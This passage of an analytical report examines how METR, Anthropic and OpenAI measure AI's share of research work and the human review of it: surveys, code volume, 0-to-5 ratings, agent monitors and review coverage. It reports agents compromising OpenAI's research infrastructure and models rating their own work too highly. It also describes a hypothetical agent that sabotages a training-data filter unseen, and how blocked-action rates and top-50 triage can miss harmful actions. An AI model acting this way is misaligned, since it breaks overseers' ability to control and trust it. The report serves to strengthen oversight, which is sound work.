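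METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

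A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if a developer withholds a single task. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show a 4% saving. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total by about half, from 38 hours to about 19.

An outside reanalysis supports this concern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% over all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts were therefore at least partly informative, so the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger speedups.

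The time a task takes has become harder to measure because developers who run agents often work on something unrelated while they wait. Some told METR that they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed up experienced developers. This conclusion is probably right, but it is based more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured effect.

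METR is considering other designs. More people might accept the rules if trials were shorter and paid more. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Inside an AI company, such a trial would mean taking AI away from some researchers for the whole trial, and the company would give up more by doing this as the models improve.

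A cheaper approach is to analyse records of work already done with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The author treats these ratios as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. The method counts everything people did with AI, so the invented researcher's dashboard would inflate this estimate just as it inflates the 4.3.

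### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

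In its review, METR found that this survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The sample was also small. If one in ten researchers at the company thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

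The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model required a higher safety level. The label on the table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 respondents nevertheless chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure. But following up only on high answers can correct overestimates of the model while leaving underestimates uncorrected.

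One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic counted this person as a no and wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mostly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

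METR recommends that future surveys include more respondents, use neutral wording, and either offer an answer such as "below 1%" or let respondents enter any percentage. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, and better wording would not fix this problem. If AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only set the direction, staff could truthfully answer that it cannot replace a colleague, even if it produced far more than they could review.

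According to Todd, Anthropic asked 18 researchers similar questions about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents. They might, but a fair check would also include follow-up discussions with the people who gave low answers.

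### Staff who no longer read the code

Some employees have commented publicly on whether staff still follow the work, which polls about speedup do not measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. He adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that staff now have no real choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another produced. As roon recalls, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

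An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another had not written any code for about five months.

These remarks are anecdotes. Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI, roon was posting on social media, and Anthropic chose its quotations from internal discussions. The remarks are good evidence that some people at leading companies have stopped reading the code, but they do not show how common this is. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the metrics Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures what staff understand.

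### Questions for a survey about review

METR's survey of 349 workers included questions about how they review AI output, but METR has not yet had the capacity to analyse the answers. A survey inside an AI company could ask about particular pieces of work. The organisers would pick five AI-written changes at random from those each respondent had approved in the past two weeks, show them to the respondent and ask about each one:

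1. What percentage of this change did you read before you approved it?
2. How many minutes did you spend on it?
3. Did you rely on an AI system's summary or review, and if so, did you check any of it against the code?
4. Could you explain now, without AI help, what the change does, why the project needed it and how it could fail?
5. What else would you have checked if you had had twice as much time?

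For experiments, the organisers would show a recent result that the respondent had accepted and ask whether they had looked at the logs or data themselves.

These questions are easier to answer than questions about uplift, because respondents only have to remember what they did, not imagine a week without AI. Letting respondents enter any percentage avoids the coarse answers of the February survey. The organisers should report missing answers separately, and an outside group should collect the responses, since people may not tell their manager that they approved something without reading it.

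Respondents would probably still overstate how much they read, so low figures are more credible than high ones. If staff say they read 30% of the changes, the true share is unlikely to be much higher, but a reported 95% would be weak evidence that they read nearly all of them. To check the answers, the company could compare the reported minutes with its own records and ask a few respondents to give the explanation they said they could give.

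The organisers also need to weight the answers by how many changes each person approves. Suppose one reviewer approves 10 changes and reads all of them, while another approves 190 and reads none. A simple average would put the share of changes read at 50%, when the two reviewers read only 5%.

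## Labs' records of how much research AI does

Surveys depend on what staff remember and how they interpret the question. AI companies also have records that avoid both problems, including code repositories, logs of agents' actions, and accounts of which projects used which chips. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from such records during 2026. These figures are better evidence than surveys for how much work AI does, but they cover how that work is checked much less well.

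### Lines of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

To calculate the share of its code written by AI, a company has to decide which lines the AI wrote. Git, the standard software for tracking code, stores an author with every commit (a saved set of edits), and a coding agent can add a note naming itself as co-author. The company can credit the agent with every line in those commits, or it can match the merged code against the agent's logged edits. If an agent writes 70 lines of a commit and an engineer writes the other 30, the agent's share is 100% by the first method and 70% by the second.

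If Anthropic's two figures cover the same code, Claude's share is probably well above 80%. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, they still write 1.6 times as much by hand as they did then. That is unlikely, since Anthropic describes them as mostly directing and reviewing. Claude would have to write at least 87.5% of the code for engineers to write no more by hand than in 2024.

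Claude's share of the code is no longer a useful warning sign because it has so little room left to rise. If it went from 80% to 100% while the total stayed the same, agents would produce only a quarter more code. The volume of code per engineer has no such limit, and it more closely reflects reviewers' workload.

The eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few heavy users could account for much of the increase. If nine engineers merge four times as much as before and a tenth merges 44 times as much, the average is eight. The baseline is also a little unclear, because Anthropic's article gives it as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024.

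Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Agents can use more lines than a person would for the same function, and they take on jobs that nobody would have done by hand, some of which are valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Even at ten minutes per fix, reading them all would take more than 133 hours, or over three working weeks.

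### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa's estimate that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output rests on the volume of code alone, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. The calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning and discussion, and assumes that AI speeds up only the code. With a Cobb–Douglas function, the uplift is

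*L* = *M*^*a*,

where *M* is the increase in code output and *a* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa sets *a* at one half, which gives an uplift of about 2.8. The result is sensitive to this choice: the uplift is 2 if researchers spent a third of their time on code, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

It depends much less on how well code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tested this with the CES function, in which a lower ρ means that a shortage of either kind of work limits research more. The table assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

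| ρ | Speedup in writing code | Time spent on code with AI | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

In the first row, AI makes coding so fast that researchers move most of their time to other work, which is now the bottleneck. In the last row, AI speeds up coding less, but researchers spend far more time on it. In both rows, researchers produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is nearly the same. Anthropic could tell which row is closest to its own situation from how its researchers spend their time.

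The more serious objection is that a line of code may be less useful than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI added about 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If AI pads code by the same factor at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, the uplift falls to about 1.5.

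Kwa replies that output per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to eight times the baseline two quarters later. AI padding the code can't explain most of that later rise unless newer models pad much more than older ones. Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone provide an uplift of about 2.5 times.

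Anthropic could test for padding fairly easily by having a model delete every line the programs don't need from samples of human-written and AI-written code, then comparing how much of each remains. The test would not identify programs that work well but serve little purpose, so people would still have to judge whether the work was worth doing.

### Rating the work from 0 to 5

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work that go beyond code: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to inform the public while the world considers slowing AI development.

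The first measurement uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper lists more than sixty tasks in the work of an AI company, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating them. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.

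| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1: marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2: assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3: collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
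| 4: leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5: autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI warns that such ratings are quite subjective.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated without leading (level 3) on at least 64%. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

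To get these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude instance assigned the level.

Claude's ratings of its own contribution may be biased. In Epoch AI's November test, models rated their own output above better work by people, and a second copy of Claude may share this bias. Anthropic could have staff rate the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. If each rating takes 20 minutes, two people would need about 250 hours in total to each rate all 378 detailed categories.

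The records may also be incomplete. A conversation in which two senior researchers drop a project leaves less text than a week of debugging, so the parts of research that depend most on people are the easiest to miss. AI's share of the work also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 of 100 kinds of task, and those 26 take up a tenth of staff time, its share is 26% when each kind of task counts equally and 10% when tasks are weighted by staff time.

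The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect gradual improvement, because the index counts only tasks that pass a threshold. For example, if a rater calls a task AI-led once Claude completes 80% of the steps without direction, an improvement from 75% to 85% on a quarter of all tasks would raise the index from zero to 25%. The rise still means that people at Anthropic handed over a lot of work, because the definition of level 4 requires them to have stopped directing it closely.

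For human review, the bigger problem is that the scale combines what AI can do with how closely people supervise it. If a researcher stops directing an experiment step by step and only approves the result, the task moves from level 3 to level 4. That can happen because the model has improved or because the researcher has run out of time. If the approval becomes a formality, the task approaches level 5. A company could report more automation only because its reviewers had fallen behind. Rating the AI's share of the work and the human supervision separately would avoid this.

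### Monitoring 30,000 agents

杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August. People cannot follow that many agents, so automated monitors do most of the watching.

Anthropic uses a live monitor that checks an agent's action before it takes effect and can block or change it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system examines the work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so highest-priority ones to people, IT之家 reports. Overall, Anthropic flags between 0.1% and 0.2% of agent activity for a closer look.

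People therefore examine about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Most are probably harmless, and ranking them by priority is sensible. But human review then depends on the ranking, and a person may never see a serious case that the system ranks 51st. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having staff read a random sample from the rest of the list each week.

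The share of blocked actions is hard to interpret for a similar reason. 杨 points out that it is neither an error rate nor a rate of dangerous behaviour. Suppose all 21,000 blocked decisions were harmful. About 2,300 other harmful actions got through in August if the monitor catches 90% of them, and about 189,000 if it catches 10%, but the published percentage is the same in both cases. The percentage also falls when agents make more trivial decisions, such as opening another file, even if the number of harmful ones stays the same.

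Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful actions the monitor catches to tell the two cases apart. It could estimate this by, for example, planting harmful actions in tests. Without that estimate, the share of actions blocked is not evidence that the oversight works.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither. Monitoring may have improved since then, but the finding is a good reason not to treat the September figures as evidence of effective oversight. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measurements like these.

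### Dividing the computing power

The third measurement covers one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Within the part of the research and development done by AI, safety research's share was about 12%.

Anthropic calls these estimates conservative. Its figure for safety research excludes work that also improves capabilities, as well as the computing power for classifiers that detect harmful use. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of the effort may be higher than its 6% share of the computing power.

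A single week is a small sample. If safety research uses 6 of 100 units of computing power in a week with a large training run, it would use 12% in a week when the total falls to 50, without anyone doing more of it. The share can also fall while safety research grows. If a company triples its computing power and halves the safety share, safety research gets 50% more computing power. A useful series would include the total as well as the share, though companies may regard the total as a trade secret.

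Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An outsider can check how many chips a company has far more easily than how well its staff understand an experiment. The purpose of each computing job is harder to verify than the number of chips, because someone has to decide whether the job counts as safety research.

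On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It reports that from then until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. In a table of chip use by model, these runs would look like ordinary training of a frontier model.

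On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore did little to reduce reviewers' workload if the work done with other models needed as much checking.

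### OpenAI's other figures

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Such uneven use is another reason to be careful with averages like Anthropic's eightfold increase in code.

Willison (2026) estimates the June figure on OpenAI's chart at about $150 a day. He guesses that the sharp rise began in late July because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may come from a more expensive model rather than more work.

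In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI does not attribute the whole increase to agents, because its computing power also grew considerably. More experiments mean more results to interpret, but the count does not distinguish a small test that takes a minute to read from a study that takes a week. The count would be more useful for judging human review if OpenAI also counted how many results a person had examined.

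OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list to classify the text that agents produce, measured in tokens (pieces of words). In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of running experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This is weak evidence that people make the plans, because a plan takes few words. An agent could write a one-page recommendation that a team follows for three months and a thousand pages of code to carry it out. Anthropic uses the same task list, but its results can't be compared with OpenAI's because Anthropic rates how far AI has taken over each task, while OpenAI counts how much agents write.

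Researchers at OpenAI also ask each other for less help. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours, where researchers could bring problems with their experiments, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI thinks this removes a bottleneck, and it probably does. But a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees it, so the company may have lost some informal review that it never recorded.

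### Why people intervene less

Both companies track how often people have to step in while an agent works. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude steadily less often over a year, including on the hardest tasks. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the tasks with the least clearly defined goals in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude judge counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

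At OpenAI, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, where length is the time a person would need. Agents needed more steering on longer tasks, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, although these may be the ones that most need careful review.

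Interventions could fall because agents make fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. In a hypothetical company, researchers give agents 100 tasks in January and another 100 in July.

| | January | July: better agents | July: less attentive people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need a correction | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of these that people notice | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Interventions | 30 | 15 | 15 |
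| Faulty results that nobody corrects | 10 | 5 | 25 |

Interventions halve in both versions of July, so if the company counts every task without an intervention as a success, its success rate rises from 70% to 85% in each. But uncorrected faults halve in one version and more than double in the other. A judge that relies on the user's reaction will miss these faults, though one that examines the work itself may notice some of them.

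The labs' agents have certainly improved, since they also do better on benchmarks where nobody intervenes. OpenAI reports that more researchers run four or more agents at once, which suggests that people also pay less attention to each agent. With 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, staff who did nothing but watch agents could give each agent-hour only about 19 minutes. The published records do not show how much each change contributed. People may also have learned to give clearer instructions or started giving agents different work.

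More access to the same kind of records might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its autumn assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it.

The most direct remedy is to have a qualified person thoroughly check a random sample of tasks in which nobody intervened. In the invented company, 6% of these July tasks would contain a fault if the agents had improved, and 29% if people had become less attentive. A sample of 100 would be enough to distinguish the two explanations, and would take 100 hours to check at an hour per task. The checker should not know how the original user judged the work.

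Labs could measure reviewers' attention separately by planting errors in the agents' work. If staff still notice three quarters of them, the fall in interventions probably comes from better agents. Later bug reports and withdrawn results would also be a check, but only after the faults had done some damage.

Records of how many agents each person runs at once, and how long a person spends with a result before approving it, could give an earlier warning. Neither proves that anyone has missed an error, since better tools can make checking faster. But if interventions and time per result both fall, the company should repeat the random check before treating the trend as good news.

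## The share of changes that people review

How often staff step in while an agent works is weak evidence of whether anyone examines the finished result. Review coverage measures this more directly. A company gives each change *i* a weight *w*ᵢ. It sets *r*ᵢ to 1 if a person examined the change to a stated standard before it took effect, and to 0 if nobody did. Then

coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

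If every weight is 1, the result is the share of changes. If the weights are line counts, it is the share of lines.

### Counting changes, lines or risk

In a hypothetical week, a company merges 90 small changes of 20 lines each and 10 risky changes of 500 lines each. The table shows the company's review coverage if staff read only the risky changes or only the small ones.

| What the company counts | Total | Staff read only the risky changes | Staff read only the small changes |
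|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 10% | 90% |
| Lines | 6,800 | 74% | 26% |
| Risky changes | 10 | 100% | 0% |

If staff review only the risky changes, the company can truthfully report a review rate of 10%, 74% or 100%, depending on what it counts. That policy is probably the better use of their time, but it looks far worse when the company reports the share of all changes reviewed.

The share of changes reviewed is also easy to distort. If agents split every small change in two, the share falls from 10% to about 5% even though people read just as much. Counting lines instead avoids this problem, but a single automatically generated file can add thousands of lines that nobody needs to read.

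The company could instead weight each change by its chance of causing an incident, such as an outage. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 for a small change and 1 in 20 for a risky one, reading the ten risky changes gives 85% coverage. This is the most useful figure for deciding where to send reviewers, but it depends on the risk estimates. A dangerous change that looks harmless has almost no weight, so skipping it barely lowers coverage.

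### What counts as review

Coverage also depends on what the reviewer has to do.

| Standard | What the reviewer does | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Clicks the button that allows the merge | The entry in the review system |
| Reading | Reads all the changed lines | Reading time compared with the length of the change |
| Running | Runs the code or repeats the analysis | The reviewer's own output |
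| Explaining | Explains without AI help what the change does and how it could fail | A record of the explanation |

Most published figures measure approval or something close to it, because review systems store approvals automatically. Running the code does not replace reading it, since a program can give the right output in every case the reviewer tries and still contain a serious fault. Being able to explain the change is the hardest standard for a reviewer to meet, and comprehension audits would test it.

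The reviewer may also have read a different version from the one that takes effect. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that agents on the Claude Code team often deal with reviewers' comments themselves, so the author may come back to a pull request that an agent has already updated. InfoQ mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Someone who read the first version in the evening may know little about the morning's version. A careful count would therefore treat lines changed after the last human reading as unread.

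### Open-source AI projects

Most of the public data on review coverage comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who reviewed a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests in 2,135 repositories owned by 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They included every public repository from 179 AI developers, but only AI projects from 45 larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

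Bodkin and colleagues looked for three traces of AI use: notes that coding tools add to commits, pull requests from the accounts of known agents, and branch names that begin with a tool's name. A branch is a separate copy of the code in which someone prepares a change. Branch names were the least reliable trace. In samples that had no other trace, they could confirm AI use for 98% of the branches with GitHub Copilot's prefix but only 42% of those with Claude's.

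Some AI tools leave no trace of their use, and some ways of merging erase the traces that other tools leave. The 17% of pull requests with detectable AI use in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore a minimum, and the group without detected AI use must contain a good deal of AI-written code.

A separate group consists of 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators and assume they are automated, but selected them only by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request counts as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. The last row of the table combines the three groups.

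| Pull requests | Merged, March 2024 | Reviewed | Merged, March 2026 | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 17,417 | 78% | 35,446 | 79% |
| AI detected | – | – | 5,800 | 72% |
| Fleet operators | 745 | 48% | 5,760 | 24% |
| All | 18,162 | 77% | 47,006 | 72% |

The overall share of pull requests that got a review fell by only five percentage points in two years, but the number that nobody reviewed more than tripled, from about 4,200 to 13,400, partly because more projects were active in 2026. The fall among fleet operators is also smaller when measured only in projects that were active throughout, where a median of 40% of their pull requests still got a review. The gap between changes with and without detected AI use disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it.

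The rate of review comments changed much more than coverage did. In early 2024, reviewed pull requests outside the fleet group received about four comments on specific lines per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for changes without it. This drop, alongside steady coverage, is consistent with reviewers still opening most changes but reading them less closely.

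There are other possible explanations, because comment counts miss a lot:

- A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment.
- Bodkin and colleagues did not count the summary that a reviewer can write at the end, and they could not see conversations elsewhere.
- AI reviewers may point out the simple mistakes first, which leaves people less to say.
- Changes may have become longer. A reviewer who leaves two comments on every change makes 20 per thousand lines if changes are 100 lines long and 10 if they are 200 lines long.

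Longer changes get less attention per line, but this matters less if the extra lines are in generated files, which the study counts. The median amount of code that the regular contributors submitted per quarter was 2.8 times as high in 2026 as in early 2024. Only 20% to 26% of pull requests outside the fleet group had any comments on specific lines, as did 3% to 7% of those from fleet operators.

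The drop in comments is reasonable evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but it does not show how much less. AI companies may also differ from open-source projects, because they can require staff to review changes and can record much more of what reviewers do.

### How many changes Anthropic merges

Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure looks like a peak rather than an average. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes the company's daily chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September. The increase from May is about sevenfold to the early September level and twelvefold to the peak.

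The unit being counted also changed between late May and mid-July, when Anthropic moved most of its changes from pull requests to a new review system called Antique. If agents submit smaller changes in the new system, part of the growth in the number of changes comes from splitting the same work into more pieces.

Even the lower figure is far more than a normal review process could handle. At 12 minutes per change, reading 2,500 changes a day takes 63 full-time reviewers, 17,000 takes 425, and 30,000 takes 750.

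In June, Anthropic still expected human review to become the bottleneck, but by October it named source control, builds and automated tests instead. Merges rose sevenfold, which would have required about seven times as many reviewer hours if each review had taken as long as before. Reviewers must therefore be spending much less time on the average change, or many changes must be getting merged without human review.

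Anthropic's statements about approval are hard to reconcile. When it introduced its automated reviewer in March, Anthropic said that the tool would not approve pull requests and that this was "still a human call". Anthropic writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that an internal version of its agent Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, while engineers own the final approval. Owning approval could mean looking at each change or being responsible for the rules under which agents merge changes. These two meanings would give very different figures for the share of changes that people review.

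### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The most detailed account of the process comes from Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. It covers Claude Code and its apps, which have their own repositories outside the main codebase. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, reviews the edits.
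2. Once the pull request is open, a further set of automated tests has to pass.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each suspected bug. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person.
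5. The tests run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change included.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public gets it. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can switch off a feature or revert the change, which means undoing it.

Only the fourth step can require a person's approval before the merge, and some changes don't need it. With the automated reviewer in March, a person always made the approval decision, but on this team at least, that is no longer the case.

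From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%.

None of these figures gives the share of changes that no person reads. The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Bodkin and colleagues count a change that only its author has seen as unreviewed. That author may have read it closely, particularly if Claude wrote it, or may have typed a one-line request and never opened the result. The team could therefore meet this goal with almost any level of reading.

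The team tracks approvals per pull request, including the median and the 95th percentile, but publishing those figures would not show what share of changes people review either. If 49% of changes had no approval and the rest had one each, the median would still be one. The useful figures would be the share of changes with no approval in each risk tier and how long reviewers spent reading the others.

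### Reverts and incidents instead of reading

Wang calls "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. The team prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, would best catch it. It tries to minimise the time people spend on review without increasing reverts or incidents. If those increase, people spend the saved time on repairs instead.

This is a sensible way to run a software product. People are slow at checking whether a program works on six operating systems, and tests do it well. Requiring a person to review every spelling correction also takes attention away from riskier changes. The fall in reverts is at least consistent with the team's claim that it has moved the work to better checks.

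But a revert only happens if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. The team may instead fix it with another change or switch the feature off. If agents make these repairs faster, the revert share can fall even if just as many faulty changes get through. Recent changes have had less time to cause trouble than older ones, so a fair comparison must track each month's changes for the same length of time, such as eight weeks. If daily volume grew as fast as it did in Anthropic's main codebase this summer, it would more than double in that time.

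The larger objection is that reverts and incidents mostly reveal faults that soon break something, and many errors in AI research do not. For example, an agent might edit a filter for training data so that it removes nearly all documents in which a programmer admits a mistake. The tests pass and the training run finishes normally. Months later, the new model tends not to report its own errors, but nobody connects this with the filter, so the change never appears in the revert rate or the incident count. Sabotage would be even harder to catch this way, because a saboteur would avoid causing visible failures.

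Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to fix, because the company has to train the model again, and may be impossible to detect. They also cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release, so human review has had some value as a proxy for quality, at least in human-written code.

Minimising human review time makes this problem worse. If human review prevents some faults that the team measures and some that it doesn't, the team will cut review until the measured faults begin to rise, without noticing the other benefits it has lost. Wang acknowledges that code review also helps a team understand its own codebase, a benefit that counts of reverts and incidents don't measure.

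People disagree partly because they have different code in mind. Users of Claude Code quickly notice when it stops working, so its incidents are fairly informative. Anthropic's research jobs use code from the main codebase, where a fault may produce a plausible but wrong result. Evidence that the process works for a product therefore does not show that it works for research code.

### What automated reviewers catch

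In a retrospective test, Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding such a reviewer. It is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through. The test also included only bugs that people had missed, so it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people do catch would get past the automated reviewer. Anthropic could measure this by running the tool on the original versions of changes that human reviewers had corrected.

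After Anthropic introduced its Claude code review tool, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This share includes comments by both people and Claude, so it could rise even if people reviewed less. A company that reports comments as a sign of human attention needs to count the two separately.

The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) objects that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In the developer's own work, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one person's logs, and a developer is more likely to ask for a second opinion on a difficult change, so the figure at Anthropic could be much lower. The objection is still sound, because having several agents vote on each suspected bug removes false alarms but can also remove real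 bugs that most copies of the same model fail to recognise.

### Tracking defects by level of review

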